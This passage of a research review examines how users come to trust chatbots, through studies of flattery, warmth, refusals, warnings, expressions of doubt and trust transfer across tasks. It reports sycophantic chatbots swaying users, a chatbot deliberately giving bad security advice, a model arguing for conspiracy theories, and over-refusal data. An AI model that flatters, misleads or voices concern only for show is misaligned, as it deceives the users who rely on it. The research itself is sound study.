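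The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered performance trust by 0.11. They also made people a little less willing to use the chatbot again. But neither warning reliably changed people's belief that they were in the right, or their willingness to apologise and make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people perceive a sycophantic AI and how much it influences them.

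That gap may be narrower than it sounds. The stronger warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the fall in performance trust, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. The fall in trust was also smaller than 0.15 standard deviations, which the researchers had set before the experiment as the smallest effect of interest, while the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.20 in people's belief that they were right. The evidence on making amends is firmer, at least for the strongest warning, where the data are compatible with an improvement of at most 0.09.

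The changes in trust were also too small to test what role trust plays in the chatbot's influence. If only half of a 0.11 fall in trust carried through to people's beliefs, even groups of roughly 650 people would usually be too small to detect the effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another explanation, that flattery may influence people by making them feel understood, validated and cared for, whatever they think of the chatbot's judgement. None of the warnings changed how strongly people had these feelings. Flattery would then be influencing people without relying on their trust. This may apply only to questions about the user's own behaviour, though, since most people who ask about the dose of a painkiller aren't hoping for a particular answer.

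### Friendly answers that users could check

A question with a correct answer is a better stand-in for the painkiller case. In *The Decision to Verify* (May 2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of its six answers were wrong. The chatbot was neutral in half the experimental conditions and warm in the other half. The warm version gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional language. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

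When the chatbot was wrong, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer (a log-odds increase of 0.72, p = .030). For someone with a 50 per cent chance of choosing a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, the warm style would raise that chance to about 67 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance would rise to about 34 per cent.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers. They suggest that people who found conflicting information online became uncertain, and that warmth then nudged them towards the chatbot. But the estimate for correct answers was almost the same (0.66, p = .057), so there is little reason to think warmth worked differently when the chatbot was wrong. For all answers together, the estimate was 0.47 and not significant (p = .077). Warmth most likely made people somewhat more inclined to agree in general,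 though even that is uncertain.

Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy either. One possible reason is that each question had four options, so some people who accepted the warm chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer. A general increase in agreement also does more harm when a chatbot is often wrong, and the study made this one wrong half the time. If a chatbot were right nine times out of ten, users would usually benefit from agreeing with it more, although its friendly tone still wouldn't help them spot the wrong answers.

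The warm style did not make people check less. Checking depended mainly on the person. While 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 never visited any. How hard people thought a question was for the chatbot mattered much more than its tone. When participants rated a question one standard deviation harder for the chatbot, their odds of accepting a wrong answer fell by about 85 per cent. However, they gave that rating after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already decided to reject the chatbot's answer.

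In a second experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found no comparable effect of warmth. They asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier in a fictional city. Participants then talked to a chatbot that argued against the experts, after which they could change their decision. With every version of the chatbot, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Praise and emojis made no detectable difference to these decisions. Used on their own, they made the chatbot less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point measure of how much confidence people had lost in the experts.

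Warmth did not detectably change trust in this experiment. People who trusted the chatbot's competence more were more likely to follow it, but emotional trust did not predict their decisions. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the emojis may have looked unprofessional, and that the neutral chatbot may already have been warm enough. Participants rated the neutral chatbot above the midpoint for warmth, which fits Kadambi and colleagues' finding that friendliness adds little beyond a medium level. Training a model to sound warm can also make its answers less accurate.

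### When the stakes rise

Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested whether a chatbot's manner in one conversation affects how people judge its advice in another. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes their experiment with 447 people in China, most of them young and well educated. Participants first talked with a chatbot about stress for 20 turns. The chatbot was caring and used emojis with some participants, and was formal and efficient with others. Participants then read a moral dilemma involving either a lesser harm or a risk of death. The chatbot advised either accepting harm to one person to help more people or refusing to cause any harm.

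Conversational style alone did little to change how much people saw the chatbot as a moral agent or as capable of moral emotions such as concern, but its effect depended on the situation. People tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy when the stakes were low, but when lives were at risk they saw more moral agency and emotion in the formal one, especially if it recommended the difficult trade-off. If the first conversation had created a general halo, it should have helped the warm chatbot in both situations.

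*How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026), a master's-style experiment on cybersecurity and public health advice, found a similar role for risk. Supportive language increased trust based on feeling, but this kind of trust predicted adherence only when the risk was low. Trust in the chatbot's competence was the strongest predictor throughout.

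These results suggest that a warm tone should matter less for a dangerous drug than for a holiday plan. That protects the woman with the painkiller only if she sees the question as dangerous. If she thinks it is a routine question about an ordinary tablet, the chatbot's tone may affect her much as it affects people when little is at stake.

### From a pleasant manner to a followed answer

The evidence for the first link, that a display makes a chatbot seem good, is strong for flattery and weak for warmth. Cheng and colleagues found higher moral trust after flattery in all three experiments, but Zhang and Zhao found that style alone made little difference to how moral the chatbot seemed. People seem to see a chatbot as more moral for taking their side than for being nice to them.

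Some evidence also bears on the second link, from seeming good to seeming able. Flattery raised trust in the chatbot's performance, and warmth raised ratings of its usefulness. But none of the researchers showed that people thought the chatbot was more able because they thought better of its morals. Its agreement with people could have raised both opinions directly, by pleasing them or by persuading them that it had judged their case correctly.

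The evidence for the third link, that people rely more on a chatbot that seems competent, is mostly correlational. In the flood-barrier experiment and in Su's, people who trusted the chatbot's competence were more likely to follow it, but neither result shows that trust was the cause. The quiz offers some experimental evidence that warmth can increase reliance, but it doesn't show that participants first came to see the chatbot as more competent.

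None of these effects can be used to estimate how a refusal affects trust, because a flattering chatbot gives users the approval they want, while the chatbot in the payslip case refused the woman's request. If much of the trust in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the pleasure of getting what one wants, a refusal could lower a user's trust even when it is the more ethical response.

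## What users infer from refusals, warnings and admissions of ignorance

When a chatbot refuses to forge a payslip, the user might conclude that conscientious people are behind it and trust its next answer more, or she might resent being lectured by software and trust it less. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, gives reasons for both reactions. People may see an ethical refusal as a legitimate safeguard and therefore as evidence of benevolence and integrity, whereas a chatbot that can't answer for lack of information may just look incompetent. But an ethical refusal also implies a judgement of the user, who may find it patronising, while most people accept that software has technical limits.

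Some evidence suggests that a chatbot seems more capable when people think it has good character. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, everyone used the same chatbot, but researchers first told some people it had caring motives, others that it had manipulative ones, and others that it had none. Those who perceived it as caring also rated it as more trustworthy and better at its job. A refusal can have this effect only if the user takes it as a sign of care.

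### How people react to being refused

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to make two requests to each of four chatbots and rate the replies, 3,840 in all. The requests were worded neutrally, but the researchers assigned a motive for each one. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes was either compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to use against particular groups. Each chatbot answered one request in full. For the other, it either refused flatly, refused with an explanation, offered something safer on a related topic, or gave a vague answer without admitting that it was withholding anything.

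Participants rated every one of these replies below a full answer. The table gives the differences in points on seven-point scales.

| Reply | Ethical appropriateness | Helpfulness | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −2.36 | −3.68 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with explanation | −1.45 | −3.08 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Safer alternative | −1.71 | −2.79 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
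| Vague answer | −0.62 | −1.42 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

Refusals frustrated participants, who also rated refusing as less ethically appropriate than answering. This counts against the idea that a refusal signals good character. Participants were most forgiving of the vague answer, the least candid of the four because it disguises the refusal.

Adding up the coefficients in Zheng and colleagues' regression suggests that refusals earned no moral credit even when the user had a malicious motive. When the assigned motive was malicious, participants rated a flat refusal 1.66 points less appropriate than a full answer, compared with 3.05 points less when the motive was harmless. For a refusal with an explanation, the gaps were 0.97 and 1.92 points. A malicious motive therefore cut the penalty for refusing by about half. Zheng and colleagues instead conclude from the regression's separate interaction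 terms that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals. Those terms are hard to interpret alone, because each combination of motive and reply appeared in only one of the two main groups of participants.

The requests may explain why even justified refusals did badly. One participant might have asked how vaccines work in order to write a speech falsely claiming that they don't. The answer would be an accurate account of vaccines, so refusing to give it protects nobody. A refusal should be easier to respect when the request itself is plainly wrong, such as one for a forged payslip.

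Pasch used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt of their own choosing to two language models and vote for the better reply. Pasch trained a classifier to sort the replies in 49,938 single-prompt comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36 per cent of the time, refusals on ethical grounds 8 per cent, and refusals for lack of ability or information 16 per cent. Against an ordinary answer, the two kinds of refusal won 4 and 13 per cent of the time, respectively.

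The penalty was again smaller when the refusal was easier to justify. When a moderation tool had flagged the prompt as seeking help with something illegal, ethical refusals won 15 per cent of comparisons, lost 34 per cent and tied the rest. Each standard deviation of extra length also added about 9 percentage points to a refusal's win rate. The chatbot in the payslip case refused an obviously illicit request and gave a reason, so its refusal probably annoyed the woman less than a typical one would. However, 70 per cent of the ethical refusals in the data were replies to prompts that the tool hadn't flagged at all. People who often get such refusals may learn to see them as a nuisance.

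People can also like a chatbot less when it does the right thing by disagreeing with them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies (2026)*, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue for or against it. They rated the chatbot more positively when it argued for the theory.

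This evidence suggests that refusals are unpopular, but it doesn't show that they make people trust later answers less. Someone who wants a forged payslip will vote for the model that forges it, but might still prefer medical advice from the one that refused. Zheng and colleagues asked about satisfaction, transparency and future use, but did not use a trust scale or include a later, unrelated task. Pasch recorded only which reply people preferred, and left out longer conversations.

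Zheng and colleagues' data could provide a partial test of whether a refusal affects trust in a chatbot's later answers. Each chatbot gave one full answer and one refusal, in random order, so some participants rated the full answer after seeing the same chatbot refuse and others rated it before. If refusals have an effect, the two sets of ratings should differ. The published regressions don't include the order of the replies.

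### What an unmarked answer seems to mean

A refusal could also raise trust without improving anyone's opinion of the chatbot's character. After seeing it object once, the woman may assume it would object again if anything were wrong. When it then names a dose without comment, she may find the lack of a warning reassuring.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that some people take the absence of a warning as a sign that a news headline is accurate. They showed 5,271 people 24 headlines, half of them true and half false. One group saw labels on six of the 12 false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them, and the other group saw no labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels lowered the perceived accuracy of labelled headlines by about 0.03 and raised that of unlabelled headlines, both true and false, by about 0.01. When the researchers asked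 some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5 per cent said that fact-checkers had examined the headline and verified it.

The effects were larger in a second experiment, in which 1,568 social media users said which headlines they would consider sharing. This time, the researchers stamped the word "FALSE" in red across three-quarters of the false headlines. The proportion of false headlines that people would share was:

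- 29.8 per cent when no headlines had stamps
- 16.1 per cent for false headlines with a stamp
- 36.2 per cent for false headlines that had escaped one

People had good reason to take a missing stamp as a sign that a headline was true. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with 16 of all 32. A missing stamp therefore raised the chance that a headline was true from 50 to 80 per cent. Pennycook and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to show that a rational reader should believe unmarked headlines more whenever some false ones carry warnings. The harm comes from the false headlines that the checkers missed, because readers believe those more too.

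The researchers also tested a remedy by showing a third group "FALSE" stamps on three-quarters of the false headlines and "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true ones. A missing stamp then meant only that nobody had checked the headline. People in this group were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps at all.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that flags some of its doubtful answers. Suppose that a share *p* of its answers are right, that it flags a share *f* of its wrong answers, and that it never flags a right one. The share of its unflagged answers that are right is then:

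*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

If the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time and flags half its errors, about 89 per cent of its unflagged answers are right. A user is therefore justified in raising her confidence in those answers from 80 to 89 per cent. But if she assumes that the chatbot flags every error, she will expect them all to be right and overtrust them by 11 percentage points.

Inferring that an unflagged answer is right becomes more dangerous when a chatbot is better at spotting its errors in one subject than in another. Suppose it is right 80 per cent of the time on both tenancy law and medicines, but flags 90 per cent of its errors about law and only 10 per cent of those about medicines. Its unflagged answers are right about 98 per cent of the time on law and about 82 per cent on medicines. A user who learns from legal questions how reliable unflagged answers are, and expects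 the same of medical ones, will overestimate their accuracy by about 16 percentage points. This overgeneralized trust requires only the assumption that the chatbot's warnings work equally well in every subject, not a belief that it is honest or kind.

A refusal to forge a document is less relevant than a warning to whether the chatbot's answers are accurate, because it marks a request as wrong rather than an answer as doubtful. The refusal would make the dose seem correct only if the woman assumed that the chatbot detects fraud and pharmacological errors by the same means, or at least with the same care. The chatbot's remark that a false document could get her into trouble may encourage that assumption, since it suggests that the chatbot is looking out for her.

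*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment (2023)* gives some reason for concern. In its experiment, a language model correctly identified 90 per cent of false political headlines, yet its fact checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. But the model was checking other people's claims, so a direct test of the implied truth effect would have a chatbot flag some of its own errors. The test would then compare how much people believe its unflagged answers with how much they believe the same answers from a chatbot that flags nothing.

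That comparison is necessary because people often accept bad advice from a chatbot that has never flagged anything. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) had 15 people set up a work computer with help from a chatbot, which gave good advice on three security tasks and then deliberately bad advice on two. Eight followed all of the bad advice and four followed some. The bad advice about antivirus software was generally convincing because it matched what people already believed, while advice to skip encryption or disable the screen lock made more of them suspicious. The chatbot gave no refusals or warnings, so the implied truth effect can't explain these results. The effect would have to increase acceptance that was already high, particularly among users who rarely check. Yazan and colleagues found that checking depends mainly on the person.

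### Admitting doubt

An admission of ignorance could work like the honesty of the student in Stellar and Willer, who pointed out a mistake that would have helped him cheat and got no credit for it. Or it could lower trust, because it reveals a gap in the chatbot's knowledge.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but they got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

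This result is encouraging for the painkiller question, because it suggests the woman would probably have been more likely to read the leaflet if the chatbot had expressed doubt about the dose. People's confidence in the system also fell, which counts against the idea that candour always makes a system seem more trustworthy. But their overall confidence doesn't show how they would treat a later answer on another subject if the system expressed no doubt about it. They might remember that the system can be wrong, or they might take the lack of doubt as a sign that the answer is right.

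In Pasch's data, users penalised expressions of doubt much less than refusals. Replies that mentioned a technical limitation but still attempted the task won 30 per cent of comparisons, nearly twice the rate for outright refusals on the same grounds. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still helped won 38 per cent, slightly more than ordinary answers, though partly because some were compared with refusals. Against ordinary answers, they won 27 per cent. A developer who wanted to please users would therefore have some reason to make a chatbot voice ethical concerns and then comply, which would display concern without the restraint that makes a refusal good conduct.

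Unlike a warning on one answer, a general notice that a text comes from AI applies to everything. It therefore gives people no reason to think better of answers without a warning, but it also doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt. Lin and Zhang tested such labels on science texts with 433 people and found that the labels made correct information less credible. Other labels had no measurable effect. *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labelled as the work of either an AI or a human expert. Most people believed the labels, but the messages were equally persuasive with either one, moving opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, labels warning specifically about flattery lowered trust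 slightly.

The null result on political messages involved arguments, which people can partly judge for themselves, whoever wrote them. A dose is harder to judge that way, so knowing its source could matter more. But a notice at the bottom of the screen saying that the chatbot can make mistakes would have appeared both when it refused to forge the payslip and when it named the dose, so it would give the woman no reason to treat the two replies differently.

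### When users go looking for faults

Most people come across refusals by accident, but some deliberately test a chatbot before relying on it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. They gave 254 people in the United States a tool for questioning a chatbot and asked them to find out whether it produced problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Over 551 conversations, participants chose their own topics, mostly related to their everyday use of chatbots, and flagged any problems they found.

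Users often failed to find the problems they expected. *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, an article from the University of Maryland, explains that users tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts. A user might confirm that a chatbot won't explain how to make a bomb, but miss a subtle social bias in its other answers. Tolsdorf thinks ordinary users, unlike professional testers who probe models systematically, lack effective strategies for finding such problems.

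After the session, participants considered the chatbot more trustworthy than before. The university's article describes the sessions as personal audits, after which users assumed that a chatbot that hadn't slipped up was reliable. This closely matches the pattern of overgeneralized trust, because someone who checks whether a chatbot will provide bomb recipes and then trusts its judgements about people has used a test of one quality as evidence of another.

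But trust rose whether or not people found a problem. If they had treated the session mainly as an audit, those who caught the chatbot misbehaving should have trusted it less. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that people instead relied on surface cues, particularly how well the chatbot performed and how useful it was. People also tended to treat its output as deliberate and reasoned. Other cues the article lists are a professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations. On this account, people came to trust the chatbot because it was fluent and helpful during testing, and its refusals may have contributed little.

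People who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag problems, even though they most needed a warning. They may have been less suspicious of the same answers, or they may have asked easier questions.

Trust ratings rose from before the session to after it, which could reflect growing familiarity with the chatbot as well as anything it did under testing. To separate these explanations, researchers could have a second group use the same chatbot for the same length of time without looking for faults. They could also make the chatbot refuse illicit requests from some testers and comply with those from others, then ask everyone how much they would trust it on a subject that nobody had tested.

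## How trust earned in one task carries over to another

Most people see a chatbot succeed far more often than they see it refuse. The woman in the payslip example may have watched hers correct a cover letter and plan a weekend away before she asked about a painkiller, and those successes could affect how much she trusts the dose it gives her. Correcting a letter at least takes ability, though not the kind needed to get a dose right. Experiments on this carry-over start with a system doing a task well or badly, so they offer no evidence about the effect of good conduct. Most then measure what people expect of the system, which offers only a little evidence about whether they rely on it.

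### From grammar to travel plans

Biswas and colleagues scripted an assistant to be right 30 per cent of the time about grammar, 60 per cent about travel plans and 90 per cent about images. Each of their 240 participants did all three tasks in random order, with ten questions per task. They answered each question themselves or let the assistant answer it, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. This produced 7,200 decisions and a record of how each person's belief changed from one question to the next.

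Participants began each task expecting roughly the same of the assistant, although it was three times as accurate about images as about grammar. Their starting beliefs about the three tasks differed by less than 3 points out of 100, after adjusting for the belief they brought from the previous task. That earlier belief mattered more. For every 10 points higher it was, the starting belief in the next task was 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4 points higher in a simpler one.

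Some of this apparent carry-over may reflect people's general trust in machines. Someone who trusts machines will rate the assistant highly at the end of the grammar task and again at the start of the travel task, even if the first experience has no effect on the second. In this experiment, each extra point on a five-point measure of general trust went with starting beliefs about 8 points higher. The carry-over remained when Biswas and colleagues controlled for knowledge of AI and enjoyment of hard thinking, but they left general trust out of that check. Their main model gives each person a separate baseline, but it assumes that this baseline is unrelated to the person's belief at the end of the previous task, and general trust could affect both.

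An appendix analysis compares each person only with themselves, which removes stable differences between people. The 3 points then shrink to 0.4, which could easily be chance. But this method tends to underestimate carry-over when each person changes tasks only twice. Someone who starts the second task unusually optimistic will probably finish it fairly optimistic too, then start the third nearer her usual level. Her starting belief therefore drops right after a high finishing belief, which hides any carry-over that did occur.

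The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. Chance decided whether people came to travel planning from grammar, where the assistant was usually wrong, or from images, where it was usually right, so people's general tendency to trust can't explain a difference between the two groups. Trust carried over, but only modestly. Each extra 10 points of accuracy in the previous task raised people's starting belief about the next one by 0.9 points, so people who came from images would start about 5 points higher than people who came from grammar.

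Its effect on reliance was probably even smaller. When people's belief in the assistant was 10 points higher, their odds of letting it answer were about 20 per cent higher. If the belief caused the choice, a 5-point head start would raise a 50 per cent chance of letting it answer to about 52 per cent.

### How quickly experience corrects a belief

A mistaken expectation does less harm if the user soon corrects it. To judge how quickly people should do so, Biswas and colleagues used the Beta-Binomial model, a standard way of updating a belief about how often something succeeds. It treats a starting belief as if the person had already seen a certain number of right and wrong answers. If she has imagined *a* right answers out of *n*, and then sees *s* right answers out of *t* real ones, her new belief should be:

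(*a* + *s*) / (*n* + *t*)

Suppose a user expects the assistant to be right about grammar 60 per cent of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen five answers, three of them right. If the next answer is right, her belief should rise to 4/6, or 67 per cent. If it is wrong, it should fall to 3/6, or 50 per cent. If she had held the belief as firmly as if she had seen 50 answers, 30 of them right, either result should change it by only about one percentage point.

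The researchers estimated *n* by asking participants, at the start of each task, what they would believe if the next answer was right and what they would believe if it was wrong. Replies of 67 and 50, for example, give an *n* of 5. The benchmark therefore compares how much people changed their minds with how much they had predicted they would.

People adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but at about half the predicted rate (0.52). At that rate, the estimate of the user in the example would rise only to about 63 per cent after a right answer and fall only to about 55 after a wrong one. After ten grammar questions with three right answers, her estimate should be 6/15, or 40 per cent, but it would still be near 50. If three-tenths of that 10-point excess carried over, she would start the travel task with an estimate about 3 points too high because of slow learning alone.

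The method may explain part of the shortfall. People may have exaggerated how much a single answer would change their minds, and random errors in their replies would also make the estimated rate too low. The strictest quality checks left 3,430 changes of belief to analyse. Looser checks left up to 6,560 and gave rates between 0.47 and 0.49, so the result doesn't depend on which replies the researchers discarded.

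These participants also learned the correct answer after every question. The woman with the painkiller won't learn whether the dose was right unless it obviously harms her, so any expectation she brings from other tasks will probably last.

### Trust as a map of tasks

A single figure for carry-over hides differences between pairs of tasks. A robot that can pick up a bottle can probably pick up a can, but it may not be able to find the door. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) tested how much the similarity between tasks affects carry-over. They showed 32 people a household robot that fetched objects and moved around a room, and a simulated self-driving car that parked and drove through junctions. Participants first sorted the tasks by type and difficulty. They then watched the machine either succeed at or fail two tasks of the same type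 and difficulty. Before and after the demonstrations, they rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted it to do three other tasks.

In the household experiment, people's trust in tasks of the same type ended up 0.28 points away from their trust in the task they had watched, compared with 1.78 points for tasks of the other type. The demonstrations changed trust in both types, but more so for the same type. Sorting the tasks beforehand may have strengthened this pattern by making people think about which ones belonged together.

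Soh and colleagues concluded that trust is better described as a function than as a single number. Their function takes a task as its input and gives the person's trust in the robot at that task, from 0 to 1. The program receives two kinds of information:

- a short description of each task, converted into 50 numbers that represent the meanings of its words
- whether the robot succeeded or failed at each task the person watched

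From these, the program learns a map on which tasks that people treat alike lie close together. In the Bayesian version, the similarity of two tasks a distance *d* apart on the map is:

exp(−*d*²)

Suppose picking up a bottle is 0.3 units from picking up a can and 1.5 units from going to the door. Their similarities to the bottle task are then about 0.91 and 0.11. If a first success with the bottle raises the robot's estimated ability at that task by one unit, it raises the estimate for the can by about 0.91 and for the door by about 0.11. The program then converts each estimate into a level of trust.

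Similarity between two tasks is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why a success might affect trust in easier tasks more than in harder ones. Soh and colleagues therefore gave the program imaginary earlier successes and failures, fitted to the data, to represent what people expected beforehand. They also built a neural network that learned its own updating rule, and a hybrid that added a learned correction to the Bayesian rule.

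The researchers tested these models by predicting ratings from people whose data they had left out, and then ratings for tasks they had left out. The table gives the average error on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One overall level of trust, updated | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
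| Bayesian function with imaginary experience | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural network | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The hybrid model had the lowest error in every test, so the type of task matters. But a model that updated only one overall level of trust achieved between half and three-quarters of the hybrid's improvement over a model that assumed constant trust. To a large extent, people seemed to have one general impression of the machine, which they adjusted for the task. Even the hybrid's predictions were off by about one point on the original seven-point scale.

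The map's accuracy is limited by the task descriptions that go into it. After one set of demonstrations, the program predicted a trust level of 0.83 in the robot's ability to "navigate to the moon", because the phrase resembles descriptions of moving around a room. No participant would make that mistake, but a chatbot user also has little besides wording to judge by, and a question about doses can look much like a question about train times.

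### From a spaceship to a warehouse

*Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2024) found much less transfer when a robot changed surroundings as well as tasks. In the first study, 26 people in virtual-reality headsets spent three minutes on a spaceship, where a robot repaired damaged tubes at their command. They then entered a virtual warehouse and rated the same robot's ability to do ten new jobs, such as stacking boxes. Another 25 people went straight to the warehouse. Median trust across the ten jobs was 3.4 out of 5 for those who had worked with the robot and 3.3 for those who had not.

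The one clear exception was fixing broken equipment. Median trust in the robot at this job was 3.5 among people who had seen it repair tubes and 2 among people who hadn't. On the spaceship, participants had seen a welding tool come out of the robot's body, so they had good reason to expect it could mend things. Nobody could have guessed from the robot's appearance in the warehouse that it had this tool.

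In the second study, 29 more people met a robot that made four mistakes during training, such as failing to recognise a damaged tube. Their median trust in the robot in the warehouse was 3.35, almost the same as in the other groups. They also had more trust in the robot to fix equipment than people who had never seen it work. However, the robot recovered from each mistake within moments and then did its job, so participants may not have thought it very faulty.

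These studies could easily have missed a moderate effect. With about 25 people in each group, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. The second study also reused the first study's groups for comparison, so its results for the welding robot do not independently confirm the earlier findings. The safest conclusion is that three minutes with a robot did not greatly change people's general trust in it.

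The third study took place online, with videos instead of headsets. 52 people watched the robot do one warehouse job, rated how much they trusted it to do another, and later rated how similar the two jobs were. Similarity did not predict trust overall. When the jobs seemed more similar, trust was higher for 12 people, lower for 23, and no different for 17. Law and colleagues concluded that how trust transfers depends on the individual. But each person rated only four pairs of jobs, so the opposite patterns could have arisen by chance and are weak evidence that people reason in opposite ways.

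Law and colleagues also suggest that people may trust a robot with every job in a warehouse because they assume somebody put it there to do warehouse work. A chatbot that accepts any question might encourage a similar assumption. If it answers a question about medicines, a user may assume its makers meant it to.

### What one answer suggests about another

The robots in these experiments did a few physical jobs, while a language model can answer questions on almost anything. Vafa and colleagues use the term *human generalization function* for how people generalize from a model's answers. It gives the probability a person assigns to the model answering question *x* correctly after seeing how it answered another question, *x′*. They collected 18,972 examples of these generalizations, using questions from 79 tests of knowledge and reasoning. For most random pairs of questions, seeing one answer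 didn't change anyone's prediction about the other, so they trained a program to find pairs where it would and used more of those.

People's generalizations followed a pattern that a program could learn. A simple program given only whether the model had answered the earlier question correctly scored 0.60 at distinguishing pairs of questions that changed people's beliefs from pairs that didn't, where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding whether both questions came from the same test raised the score to 0.69. A small language model given the text of the questions reached 0.81. People therefore seem to respond to what the questions are about, not just to whether they belong to the same subject.

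Users who trust an AI system only with tasks that resemble its successes are being careful, but they could still be wrong about models like Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. Vafa and colleagues give examples. The model correctly kept track of footballers as they swapped positions, which made people more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that puzzle wrong. It also answered a question about the philosopher David Hume's theory of morality, but failed to tell which of two short stories described a clearly immoral act.

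The researchers also reported that larger models can mislead people more when mistakes are serious. They scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. For a user who relies on a model only when she is at least 99 per cent sure, the score counts a wrong answer 99 times as much as a right one. On that measure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Because wrong answers count so heavily, the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about them. People were therefore about 62 per cent confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61 per cent confident in Alpaca's, according to the program that estimated their beliefs. That difference is too small to support much of a warning about large models, and all eight models are now old. People's high confidence in wrong answers from every model is more worrying.

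### When a task looks easy

Difficulty affects transfer separately from similarity. In the driving experiment by Soh and colleagues, people who saw the car succeed at one task gave easier tasks trust ratings that differed from their rating of that task by 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for harder tasks. Some of that difference may have existed before the demonstration, because people already expect machines to struggle with hard tasks. The language-model survey by Vafa and colleagues also suggests that difficulty matters. They estimated that a wrong answer had a 46 per cent chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32 per cent for a right answer. In one of their examples, a right answer to a simple question about colour did little for people's confidence about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was likely to change it.

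Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain this pattern with what they call the Ability Model. People assume that a system has some overall level of ability, and that its chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Suppose a system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one solves 95 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak one solves 80 and 20 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that it is strong:

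- 75 per cent after it solves a hard problem
- 54 per cent after it solves an easy one
- 33 per cent after it fails a hard one
- 20 per cent after it fails an easy one

This reasoning works well for people, because problems that most people find hard are usually hard for any particular person. Dreyfuss and Raux use the term *human projection* for the mistake of assuming that the same problems are hard for AI.

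To test for it, they gave 414 school mathematics problems to an early version of ChatGPT. It solved 82 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. When 10 per cent more people had failed a problem, participants lowered their prediction by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The right adjustment would have been 10 points for a person and about zero for ChatGPT. Participants therefore gave human difficulty less weight when predicting ChatGPT's performance, but still too much. They also became more confident in ChatGPT after it solved a hard problem than after an easy one.

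Projection can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some unhelpful answers from Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. Some parents saw understandable mistakes, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. Others saw answers that were equally useless but much stranger. The strange answers reduced trust by 75 per cent more than the understandable mistakes did. Of the parents who saw strange answers, 39 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw understandable mistakes. Only about 6 parents in the first group (1.3 per cent) and 15 in the second (3.3 per cent) went on to use the chatbot, so the evidence on later behaviour is limited.

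### One agent or many tools

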